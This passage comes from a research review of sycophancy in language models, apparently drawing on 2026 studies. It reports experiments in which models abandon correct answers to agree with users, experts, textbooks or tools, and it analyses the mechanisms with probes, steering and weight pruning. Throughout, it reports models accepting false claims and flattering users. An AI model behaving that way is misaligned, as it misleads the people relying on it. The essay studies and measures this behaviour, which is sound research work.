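A harder test used questions about common misconceptions, on which the model accepted the user's misinformation in 49.8 percent of its replies before steering. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour at least 4.5 times as much as either of the others. This is better evidence, although the model agreed with a true claim in only 6.2 percent of replies, so genuine agreement may again have had little room to change. Vennemeyer and colleagues also compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The two kinds of agreement had a similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. The model therefore distinguishes agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one by the middle of the network, which fits Pandey's finding that models register the user's error.

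Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated factual claims from matters of opinion. In their conversations, the model first corrects the user's false claim or stays neutral about the user's opinion. The user then pushes back, and the model either gives in or holds its position. The researchers trained probes on one kind of conversation to detect when the model gives in, then tested them on both kinds. Each score in the table is the probability that the probe ranks a reply that gives in above one that does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

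| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | Factual claims | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual claims | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Factual claims | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy almost identically, while Llama represents them quite differently. The steering directions for the two kinds showed the same contrast, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Steering with a direction from one kind of conversation also affected the other kind much less in Llama than in Gemma. A result about sycophancy in one model may therefore not hold in another, even when both models give in to users.

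Pandey found no such exception. In the models tested, agreement on matters of opinion involved many of the same heads as agreement with false claims, but their directions were nearly unrelated, with a similarity below 0.14. The difference between the studies may come from when they took measurements. Pandey measured at the last token of the prompt, before the model replied, while Baez and colleagues measured at the end of the reply, after the model had written that the user was right. Gemma's common direction might therefore partly represent having just conceded, rather than whatever led the model to concede.

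Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by its apparent motive. They put Gemma-2-9B in 948 situations involving social pressure and used system prompts to make it agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. GPT-4o-mini, which saw only the replies, identified the model's instructions 57.8 percent of the time. From layer 14, the first layer the researchers examined, probes on the model's internal states distinguished the three kinds of sycophancy perfectly.

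The probes may have detected only the different system prompts. Jain and colleagues therefore also used situations that encourage each mode without a system prompt, and the probes were still 96.7 percent accurate. But those situations also differ in wording, and the researchers acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text.

The ablations give less support for three separate mechanisms. Of the 96 heads that Jain and colleagues tested, 26 mattered more for the warm mode than for the other two, and none mattered specifically for either of the others. Switching off the most important heads for the warm mode together caused less than 5 percent as much disruption as removing the whole layer's activity. So although the modes are easy to tell apart inside the model, they depend on mostly the same heads.

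## The same false claim from a user, an expert, a textbook or a tool

Most of the experiments on attention heads used only claims from the user. Researchers can change only who makes the claim to test whether a friend, a professor or a textbook has the same effect. The results are relevant to three explanations of why models defer to users.

On the approval account, models agree with users because training rewarded them for pleasing users. A textbook doesn't rate replies, so the user should have more influence than other sources. On the minds account, deference depends on a mechanism for representing beliefs. Users, friends and professors all have beliefs, so their claims should have similar effects, and claims from textbooks and tools should have a different effect. On the updating account, a model treats any claim in its prompt as evidence and gives it more weight the more reliable the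 source seems.

| Comparison | Approval | Minds | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and professor | User has more influence | Similar | Professor has more influence |
| User and friend, neither with any support | User has more influence | Similar | Similar |
| Professor and equally reliable textbook | Similar | Different | Similar |
| User can or cannot see the answer | Less deference if not | No difference | No difference |

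The minds account makes the least definite predictions. A mechanism for beliefs might also track how much each person knows, in which case a professor could have more influence than a friend. The most informative test of this account therefore compares a person with a document that seems equally reliable.

### Why approval is a plausible explanation

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict these ratings, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the preference model scores highly. If people like to hear that they are right, the chatbot will learn to tell them so. The main evidence that this happens comes from Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2024). In Shapira and colleagues' summary, both people and preference models give higher ratings to replies that affirm the user, so training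 rewards agreement even when the user is factually wrong.

In a 2025 statement quoted on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, OpenAI said that an update to ChatGPT had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. This is the company's own diagnosis of an update that changed several things at once, but it is what we would expect from the approval account.

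Some current models still follow the user's stance closely. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models on 349 propositions, with prompts that ranged from sceptical to convinced. They removed prompts that contained new evidence, and used other models to judge how much confidence each prompt and each reply expressed. They then estimated the slope β in

$$\text{logit}(\text{confidence in reply}) = \alpha + \beta \times \text{logit}(\text{confidence in prompt})$$

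and multiplied it by 100. Claude Fable 5 scored about 0 and GLM-5.2 scored 28. With a score of 28, a model that gives a claim a 50 percent chance when the user does too would give it about 65 percent when the user seems 90 percent sure.

Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted than when the user discussed whether it was true. On these tasks, the leading models scored between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19, even though Botas and colleagues kept only tasks for which the truth clearly mattered. The user offers no better evidence in these prompts, so the increase looks more like accommodating the user than updating on evidence. But these results cover only claims made by users, and a request to write something also gives the model a reason to proceed with the task.

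None of this shows that models treat a user's claims differently from claims in other sources. Someone who pastes in a textbook passage probably also likes a reply that uses it, so training on ratings could teach a model to rely on anything in the prompt. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argue that a reply is sycophantic only if it shifts towards a cue from the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. A mistake that a model takes from a textbook would then not count as sycophancy, even if the same process caused it, so this definition cannot settle whether the user is a special case.

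### One added sentence

Shapira and colleagues tested four frontier models from 2026: GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and kept those that a model answered correctly on its own. They then added a claim endorsing a wrong answer and measured how often the model switched to that answer. The wrong answer was always the one another model, Llama-3.3-70B, picked as the most plausible.

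| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| User | "I believe the answer is B" |
| Neutral third party | "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was B" |
| Expert | "A professor who teaches this subject says the answer is B" |
| Reference work | "A standard textbook for this subject gives the answer as B" |
| Several sources | "Multiple independent sources agree that the answer is B" |
| Tool | The model calls a lookup tool, which returns B |

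All of these sources led models to abandon right answers, but the credible ones did so far more often than the user, which is the opposite of what the approval account predicts. The lookup tool was among the most influential. When the user reported that the tool had returned B, most models followed the claim nearly as often as when they had called the tool themselves, and much more often than when the user gave B as their own opinion.

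In a second experiment, the claim came from "an independent source" that was right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. Models followed it more often as its stated accuracy rose. Some increase is reasonable, and Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, its endorsement of B should change the odds of B against the model's own answer, D, as follows, where *p* is the source's accuracy:

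$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{claim})}{P(D \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(B)}{P(D)} \times \frac{9p}{1-p}$$

The last term is 2.25 for a source that is right 20 percent of the time, 9 for 50 percent and 81 for 90 percent. Suppose a model gives D a 90 percent chance and B a 5 percent chance, so that D is 18 times as likely. It should keep D if either of the two less accurate sources claims B, and switch to B if the most accurate one does. These values are somewhat too high, because Shapira and colleagues chose a tempting wrong answer, which real sources would also tend to choose when they were wrong. Their results show that models respond to a source's accuracy in the right direction, but not that they respond by the right amount.

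A third experiment put two wrong answers in the same prompt, for example one from a university professor and one from the user. Shapira and colleagues swapped the answers between the two sources and varied the order of the sentences, so neither the content of the answers nor their order could explain the result. When models changed their answer, they switched to the more trustworthy source's answer more often than to the user's, often by a large margin. This is hard to explain if models change their answers mainly to please the user, because adopting the professor's answer means rejecting the user's.

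One result does favour the approval account. Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Neither has any stated expertise, so the updating account predicts little difference. The wording might explain some of the difference, since first-person statements also have more influence in other experiments. A user who writes "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was B" also doesn't say whether they accept that answer, and may have asked because they were unsure. Even so, the user may have some influence unrelated to reliability.

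### When the user cannot see the answer

If a model agrees with users only to please them, it should agree less when the user will never see its answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling the model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they told the model that the score depended only on factual correctness.

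If the two versions had the same effect, the models might have ignored the instructions. Shapira and colleagues therefore asked them who would receive the answer, whether the user could respond and what determined the score. They also added a second decision to the prompt. In one version of this decision, choosing RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing if only the grader did, while SAFE always earned 0.4. In other versions SAFE was always better, so a model could not succeed just by choosing RELAY whenever the user was present. According to Shapira and colleagues, these checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer and could use this information.

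The user's false claim moved models towards the wrong answer by a similar amount in both audience conditions.

This is good evidence against the idea that models agree in order to please the user who will read the reply. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that training on human ratings left models with a habit of agreeing. Such a habit doesn't depend on having a user to please, so "I believe the answer is B" could trigger it in both conditions. It would still leave the greater influence of professors, textbooks and tools to be explained.

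### The user against a friend

Comparing the user with a friend is a better test of approval, because neither is an obviously reliable source. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) describes a bet in which the user and a friend give different answers to a factual question, and the model has to say who wins. The table shows how often each model wrongly awarded the bet, averaged over both orders of the answers in the prompt.

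| Wrong decisions (%) | User wrongly wins | Friend wrongly wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 18 | 6 |
| Mistral Large | 6 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3 | 17 |

GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the user, while Mistral and Claude favoured the friend. All four models were also more likely to side with whoever the prompt mentioned second. Ben Natan and Tsur used only 100 questions. They asked each version 50 times, but at a setting that normally produces the same answer every time, so the repetitions add little and the significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

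The preference for the friend disappeared when Ben Natan and Tsur asked "Am I right?" and "Is my friend right?" in separate prompts. All four models then said yes to the user more often than to the friend, although for one of them the difference was within the margin of error. They suggest that models may have learned to be fair when agreeing with the user would harm someone else. These models are old, but the experiment shows that a preference for the user can depend on whether the prompt includes someone with a competing interest.

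Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, propose a way to measure the user's extra influence. They ask a model how likely an outcome is when the prompt contains no opinion, when an unspecified person predicts the outcome, and when the user predicts it. The extra influence is

$$\Delta_{\text{user}} = \text{logit}\,P(X \mid \text{user predicts } X) - \text{logit}\,P(X \mid \text{someone else predicts } X)$$

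This subtracts whatever the model would learn from anybody's prediction. Atwell and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of how a conversation will end and to moral and cultural judgments, where there may be no agreed answer, and report robust evidence of sycophantic shifts. They point out that a user who mentions only one person's prediction might seem to agree with it. The comparison could therefore contain some sycophancy too, which would make the measure too low.

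### People of different ranks, and documents

The experiments by Joswin and colleagues with medical hints are a useful test of the minds account because every source is a person who "thinks" the answer is B. Only the person's rank changes. In Gemma-2-9B, a hint from a first-year medical student changed 68 right answers, one from a third-year student changed 117, and one from a chief resident changed 291. A board-certified physician had the largest effect in all three models. A mechanism that responded only to the presence of a belief would not produce this gradient, so any mechanism for minds would have to take expertise into account. (The size of the effect is less clear. Joswin and colleagues give a baseline of about 60 percent, but describe the questions as ones that the models got right without a hint, which would make it 100.)

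Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a user's claimed expertise hardly mattered. Joswin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different results. Their own study used recognised professional roles instead of general descriptions of skill, and it matched the role to the subject, whereas in Wang's study a novice in statistics might answer a question about quantum computing. Models may also discount what users say about themselves, since anyone can claim to be a professor. All these differences affect how good the evidence seems, as the updating account requires.

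In one of their examples, however, Gemma seems to defer to a physician without updating. It reasoned that a patient with untreated diabetes would have low bicarbonate in the urine, then chose the physician's option, in which it was high. The same reasoning had led it to the right option when there was no hint. If the model had treated the physician's opinion as evidence about the patient, we might expect its reasoning to change along with its answer. A model can therefore defer without any visible change of mind even when the source is not the user.

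*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports a similar gradient for correct and incorrect endorsements, both in models that reason at length before answering and in models that don't. Correct endorsements improved accuracy, so responding to expertise can be useful. But when an expert was wrong, models made more mistakes and could become more confident in them.

Related studies of "knowledge conflict" test what happens when a document contradicts what a model learned in training. According to Shapira and colleagues, they show that models often accept the document if it seems convincing. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) instead set sources against each other in 13 models. Overall, the models preferred governments, then newspapers, with ordinary people and social media users last. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The updating account predicts this ranking,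 because people usually have good reason to trust an official statistic more than a stranger's post. The split between institutions and people therefore does not by itself support the minds account.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between a user and a document in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. After a model answered a question wrongly, they showed it supporting evidence, such as a Wikipedia passage. They introduced the same text either as "a reference note" or with the words "I think".

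| Wrong answers corrected (%) | Reference note | User's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 40.0 |

On average, attributing the evidence to the user made it less effective in every model. This counts against the approval account, because accepting the user's claim would have been both agreeable and correct. The one exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the user's version worked slightly better in all four models. Part of the difference could also come from the wording of the prompt, since "I think" is an odd way to introduce an encyclopedia entry.

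### Models that resist users also resist corrections

If models defer to users as part of a general process of updating, those that defer less should also accept fewer good corrections. Shapira and colleagues tested this with questions where the model was right and the added claim was wrong half the time, and the reverse was true the other half.

| Claims adopted (%) | From the user | From a credible source |
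|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78 | 98 |

If the two halves count equally, Opus 5 accepted at most 54 percent of the right answers that credible sources offered. Sonnet 5 had the opposite problem and accepted at least 96 percent of their wrong answers. Opus 5 also distinguished less between the sources. Its odds of adopting a claim were about 1.4 times as high for a credible source as for the user, compared with about 14 times for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would seem much better on a test of only the user's claims, but its low score for sycophancy seems to come more from resisting claims in general than from distinguishing well between sources.

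A difference between two models could simply reflect how confident each is in its first answer, so Shapira and colleagues also compared each model before and after trying to reduce its sycophancy. They gave all the models system prompts that warned against deferring to the user, and they also used steering on two open-weight models. With either method, models followed users and credible sources less often, and the two reductions were closely correlated, at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones.

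The system prompts mention only the user, but they also affect how much the model defers to other sources. The simpler explanation is that the user typed the prompt, even when it includes "A standard textbook gives the answer as B", so a model warned about the user's claims could reasonably distrust the user's report of a textbook too. The effect may instead mean that the two kinds of deference are hard to separate. If the simpler explanation is right, the warning should matter less for an answer that the model gets from a tool, so separate results for tools would help to decide between the two.

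Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained models instead of prompting them. In one case, training Llama-3.1-8B to keep its right answers under pressure made it give in 33 points less often, but also made it accept corrections from a reference note 54 points less often. The trade-off did not appear on questions about less famous people and works, where the same kind of training made the model 42 points less likely to give in and 10 points more likely to accept a correction. When they trained models both to resist pressure and to accept corrections, they avoided the trade-off in 9 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

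### Evidence that users and sources differ

The strongest evidence against a single process comes from Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. For each trivia question, they attributed the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The table shows how many percentage points each attribution added to the rate of wrong answers in five of their eight models.

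| Increase in wrong answers | Verified source | User |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5 | −3.1 |
| Grok-4.20 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

In the other three models, the user had nearly as much influence as the source. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 almost entirely ignored the user but often followed the source. Opus 5 deferred little to users or other sources, but these two models show that the two don't always go together. However, their behavior also fits the updating account if they have learned that a stranger's claim to be an expert is weak evidence but still accept the word "verified" without question.

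Kumar and Chopra then looked inside the open-weight models. They used the same method as Vennemeyer and colleagues to find a "source direction" and a "user direction", comparing prompts that contained each claim with prompts that contained neither. To remove a direction *v* of length 1 from an internal state *h*, they computed

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The next table shows how this changed the rate of wrong answers, in percentage points, in the three models where the test worked as intended.

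| Model | Direction removed | After the source's claim | After the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Qwen and GPT-OSS show a double dissociation, so unequal difficulty cannot explain the result. The pattern is less clear in OLMo, where removing the source direction reduced deference to the user at least as much as removing the user direction did.

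The two directions are nevertheless very similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both consist mostly of a shared signal that someone has endorsed an answer, plus a smaller part specific to the source or the user. Consistent with this, adding a direction they found for endorsements by the verified source made GPT-OSS more likely to give in to a user who repeatedly insisted on a false premise. It did so in 91 percent of conversations, compared with 39 percent without the added direction.

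It is less clear what the specific parts represent. The two claims differ in speaker, apparent reliability and wording. Even in a version that quoted the same sentence each time, the prompt described one speaker as "a verified expert source" and the other only as "the user". The source direction could therefore represent verification, and the user direction an unverified personal opinion. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the speaker's identity. If removing the user direction also reduced deference to a friend, the direction would not be specific to the user. Finding no effect on a friend's claim would be much better evidence for the approval account.

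### Reliability and kind of source vary together

The approval account fails as a general explanation because professors, textbooks and tools have more influence than the user, and hiding the answer from the user makes little difference. The account might still explain why the user has more influence than a neutral third party, and why models defer more when the user assigns a task.

The simplest version of the minds account also fails, because the user, a friend and a professor do not have similar effects, and a physician has far more influence than a medical student. The updating account correctly predicts most of these results, including the effect of stated accuracy and the small difference in influence between a tool's result and a user's report of it.

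However, the prompts mostly compare credible documents, tools and experts with users and friends whose reliability is unknown. No experiment here includes a friend who is nearly always right or a textbook full of mistakes. The same results could therefore come from two separate mechanisms, one for minds that takes a person's expertise into account and another for documents and tools. The only direct measure of reliability in these experiments is stated accuracy, which Shapira and colleagues gave for "an independent source" that could be either a person or a document.

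Researchers could remove this ambiguity by giving each kind of source the same stated accuracy. Each prompt would describe a user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or a tool as having been right on 20, 50 or 90 percent of similar questions. The updating account predicts that all five would have about the same influence at the same accuracy. Greater influence from the user than from the other four would support the approval account. A difference in influence between the three people and the textbook and tool would support the minds account, provided it remained when all five sentences used the same verb.

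## Removing the weights that support sycophancy

If models defer to users and to textbooks through the same mechanism, damaging that mechanism should reduce both kinds of deference, even if researchers locate it using only examples with users. Shapira and colleagues tested this by setting 1,000 weights to zero in each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The pruned models gave in to users less often but also responded less to experts, textbooks and tools, including when those sources were right.

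### How to choose the weights

The method comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, who used it to find weights that models need in order to comply with harmful requests. It estimates how removing a single weight would affect a particular reply. The loss ℓ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that reply, so a higher loss means a less likely reply. For a weight *w*, the estimated change in loss is

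$$\Delta(w) = -w \, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

The gradient ∂ℓ/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes, and setting *w* to zero changes *w* by −*w*. For example, if a weight is 0.02 and its gradient is −0.5, its score is 0.01, so removing the weight should make the reply about 1 percent less likely. If the gradient were +0.5 instead, removing the weight should make the reply about 1 percent more likely.

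Each weight gets two scores. The pruning score is the average of Δ over 512 examples in which the model gives in to a user. If it is high, removing the weight should make sycophantic replies less likely. The protection score is the average absolute value of Δ over 512 examples of behaviour worth keeping, half of them general instructions and half factual questions with no opinion attached. It uses absolute values because a weight that makes some good replies more likely and others less likely is still important, but its effects would cancel out in an ordinary average.

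Shapira and colleagues exempted from removal the 0.005 percent of weights with the highest protection scores in each weight matrix. They ranked the remaining weights in each matrix by pruning score, then removed the 1,000 highest-ranked weights across the whole model, or about one in ten million.

The sycophantic examples use multiple-choice questions on common sense and school science that both models could answer unaided. In half of the examples, the user endorses a wrong answer, such as tentatively picking "band" instead of "symphony" as the group of musicians that would include a cellist. In the other half, the user doubts the right answer without naming another. The user is never right and nobody else makes a claim, so any change in how the pruned model responds to a professor or to a correct suggestion is a side effect.

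Each weight is scored separately, so the scores can be inaccurate for weights that matter only in combination. This could make the selection worse, but it doesn't bias the results, which come from testing the models with the weights removed. As a control, Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices.

### Less sycophancy and little other damage

The table shows how often each model gave up a right answer under pressure from the user.

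| Right answers given up (%) | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same wording | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| Close paraphrases | 57.6 | 40.3 | 50.6 | 27.9 |
| New dataset, same wording | 58.9 | 39.0 | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| User wants a particular answer | 57.7 | 38.7 | 73.6 | 36.0 |
| User objects to the model's answer | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
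| User gives an argument | 89.7 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 45.5 |

Removing random weights left Llama's rate in the top row at 57.4 percent and Qwen's at 50.8. The targeted weights therefore affect sycophancy specifically, and not only the phrases used to find them. A probe trained to recognise sycophantic replies was less robust. It was over 99 percent accurate on close paraphrases but, at the same threshold, no better than chance when the user objected to an earlier answer.

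The pruned Llama still gives in on more than a third of the questions in the top row, so these 1,000 weights are only part of what makes it sycophantic. Orgad and colleagues note that the method can show that a behaviour depends on certain weights, but that those weights are not the whole mechanism, and a model that kept only them would not work.

Pruning changed general abilities little. Across 12 tests of reading, knowledge, coding and learning from examples, Llama's largest loss was 3.2 points and Qwen's was 3.7. Telling Llama in a system prompt to check the user's claims before agreeing reduced sycophancy more than pruning did, to 21.8 percent in the top row, but lowered its score on trivia questions from 62.4 to 37.2. Pruning left that score at 61.6, so pruning is a much better way to find out what else depends on the same mechanism.

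Two of the 12 tests check whether the pruned models can still learn from the prompt. The model sees 8 or 12 examples in which made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar" stand for positive and negative reviews or for news topics, and it has to label a new one. Llama scored 90 percent on the reviews before pruning and 88 after, which is good evidence that it had not simply stopped using its context. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, which scored only 62 percent before pruning and 68 after on a task where guessing gives 50. Each test had only 100 questions, so changes of a few points could be due to chance.

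### The effect on users and on reliable sources

Shapira and colleagues next gave the pruned models claims from professors, textbooks, tools and other sources that the prompt described as reliable. How often a model changes its answer is a coarse measure, because a claim can make an answer much more likely without making it the favourite. They therefore also measured the shift in log-odds:

$$\text{shift} = \text{logit}\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{claim}) - \text{logit}\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{no claim})$$

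When a claim only casts doubt on the model's answer, the shift is how much that answer's log-odds fall. A positive shift therefore always means the model moved toward the claim. The percentages in brackets show how much of the shift disappeared after pruning.

| Claim | From the user | From a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | | |
| Asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 to 3.63 (−35%) | 6.49 to 3.88 (−40%) |
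| Doubts the right answer | 3.33 to 2.97 (−11%) | 4.24 to 3.68 (−13%) |
| Asserts the right answer | 5.91 to 2.95 (−50%) | 6.14 to 2.86 (−53%) |
| Doubts a wrong answer | 1.59 to 1.32 (−17%) | 1.84 to 1.57 (−15%) |
| **Qwen** | | |
| Asserts a wrong answer | 16.37 to 9.42 (−42%) | 24.97 to 15.91 (−36%) |
| Doubts the right answer | 14.05 to 8.53 (−39%) | 22.61 to 13.43 (−41%) |
| Asserts the right answer | 19.06 to 13.29 (−30%) | 24.86 to 18.72 (−25%) |
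| Doubts a wrong answer | 11.71 to 7.63 (−35%) | 17.20 to 11.29 (−34%) |

A shift of 5.59 multiplies the odds of an answer by about 270, and a shift of 3.63 by about 38. If Llama gave a wrong answer a 1 percent chance without the user's endorsement, the endorsement would raise this to about 73 percent before pruning and 28 percent after. Qwen's shifts are so large because its probabilities are usually very close to 0 or 1. Even after pruning, a user's wrong claim multiplies Qwen's odds of the wrong answer by about 12,000, so the two models' shifts are hard to compare except as percentages.

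Within each row, the shares of influence that users and reliable sources lost differed by at most about six percentage points. When a claim asserted an answer, sources lost slightly more than users in Llama and slightly less in Qwen. The examples used to choose the weights contained no source other than users, so if the removed weights mostly handled users' claims, users should have lost much more than sources in both models.

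Pruning also reduced the effect of useful corrections. In Llama, the influence of right answers fell by about half, a larger drop than for wrong answers. This comparison is loose because the right answers accompany questions that the model initially got wrong, which are probably harder. In Qwen, wrong answers lost more influence than right ones, but a correct answer from a reliable source still lost a quarter of its effect. Pruning made both models less responsive to claims without making them much better at telling which claims to accept.

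In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of doubts much less than that of assertions, although half of the examples used to choose the weights were doubts. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that "Are you sure?" and a claim that included an answer involved mostly different early attention heads in the same model. The weights removed from Llama may therefore mainly help it adopt an answer named in the prompt. Qwen shows no such difference between doubts and assertions.

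### Choosing the weights again without any users

Weights that are important for sycophancy could also affect how the model uses other sources, even if other weights matter more for those sources. Shapira and colleagues therefore repeated the selection with 512 examples in which the model follows a reliable source and the user expresses no view. The table shows how many of the original 1,000 weights also appeared in the resulting set and in three others.

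| Examples used for the other set | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| New sycophantic examples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| Reliable sources, right and wrong claims | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| Reliable sources, wrong claims only | 37.5% | 28.2% |
| Trivia questions without any claims | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Two random sets of 1,000 weights would almost never share even one weight, so an overlap of about a third is far above chance. The trivia questions show that the overlap doesn't come simply from recalling facts. They are a slightly weak control, because they ask for an answer in words while the other examples offer options. Weights that help a model choose a lettered option could appear in the other sets but not in the trivia set. However, the protected examples include ordinary multiple-choice questions, which should have kept the most important of these weights out of the selection.

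The top row is the best guide to the highest overlap we could expect, since even a second selection for sycophancy doesn't recover every weight. The overlap for reliable sources is a bit less than half the overlap for that repeat selection.

### A shared mechanism with room for something else

There is strong evidence that deferring to users and deferring to other sources share a mechanism. Weights chosen only for their role in deferring to users mattered about as much for deferring to other sources, and many of them reappeared when the examples contained no users' opinions. Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with neurons and attention heads. They ranked each neuron and head by how much it contributed when a user's pressure weakened a right answer and, separately, when a reference note helped correct a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons and 26 to 35 of the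 top 50 heads were the same in both cases, depending on the model.

Some of that overlap may arise because Ma and colleagues compared each conversation with one that had no follow-up message, so a neuron that responds to any follow-up could appear in both lists. In three of their four models, the neurons were also most concentrated in the last layer, where they may influence the final choice of answer regardless of what led to it. The weight experiment is better evidence because it tests what happens when the shared parts are removed.

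But more than 60 percent of the weights chosen for sycophancy did not reappear in the set for reliable sources. Some of these weights could be specific to users, and the opinion heads are one place to look for them. Others could be specific to unsupported claims, since the sources' claims came with evidence of reliability and the user's did not. Some could also depend on the wording. The repeat selection for sycophancy used the same sentence templates, but the selection for reliable sources used new ones, which may account for some of the drop in overlap from 85 to 39 percent in Llama. The truth of the claims explains little, because the overlap hardly changed when only wrong claims from the sources were used.

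Selecting weights using a neutral third party, such as a friend with no stated expertise, would help to separate these possibilities. If those weights matched the sycophancy set almost as well as a repeat selection does, few of the sycophancy weights would be specific to users. Researchers could also remove only the roughly 600 weights in Llama that did not reappear for reliable sources. If the model then gave in less to users but followed friends and professors as before, that would be good evidence that some weights are specific to users.

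The results for users' wishes fit poorly with the idea that the shared mechanism weighs evidence. In these prompts, the user writes something like "I'd be pleased if you said B", which gives no reason to think B is correct. Qwen nevertheless followed wishes more often than stated beliefs, and pruning halved this. The removed weights may do something cruder than weigh evidence, such as favour whichever answer the prompt promotes. Alternatively, the models may have treated the wish as a request and followed it.

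The shared weights might also handle any claim a user presents, including a report of what a textbook states. Answers returned by a tool could test this, but the results above group them with the other sources.

Even if the mechanism is mostly shared, it may be possible to adjust the two kinds of deference separately. Ma and colleagues calculated one steering direction for giving in to pressure and another for accepting evidence, then removed from each the part it shared with the other. Of 36 settings, 10 then improved corrections without increasing sycophancy, up from 5. The gains were small and differed between models, and the experiment tested the difference between pressure and evidence, not between users and other sources.

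### Flattery and validation

If the removed weights served a general tendency to please the user, pruning should also have reduced flattery. Shapira and colleagues tested whether the models still gave overly positive feedback on users' mathematics, arguments and poems. If anything, the average score for positive feedback rose, from 49.4 to 49.9 percent in Llama and from 42.2 to 47.9 percent in Qwen. Scores on individual tasks moved in both directions by up to 18 points, but judging from the percentages, the test may have included as few as 22 arguments and 28 poems. Removing random weights also changed Llama's score on arguments by 9 points.

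They also measured social sycophancy, such as validating users' feelings or accepting their framing of a personal problem. Its average rates started between 92 and 98 percent and fell by less than two points. With rates this high, the tendency could have weakened and still produced the behaviour nearly every time. In a test of moral judgments, the share that the models reversed under pressure fell only from 33 to 28 percent in Llama and from 54 to 52 percent in Qwen.

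These results are too imprecise to rule out a small effect, but they do not support a single mechanism for pleasing users. They are consistent with earlier steering experiments that changed flattery and agreement separately. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four personas of one model and found a similar separation in behaviour. How often a persona changed its factual answers under pressure did not necessarily predict how positive it was about the user's work.

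### Whether the pruned models can still report a belief

All these tests measure which claims the models adopt. Shapira and colleagues did not ask the pruned models what the user believes, where Ana thinks her keys are, or what a false note states. Their closest test was BoolQ, in which the model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. Llama scored 85.0 percent before pruning and 84.4 after, so it could still use a document to answer a question. But BoolQ doesn't contrast the passage with the facts, so a good score doesn't show that the model can report a false statement without endorsing it.

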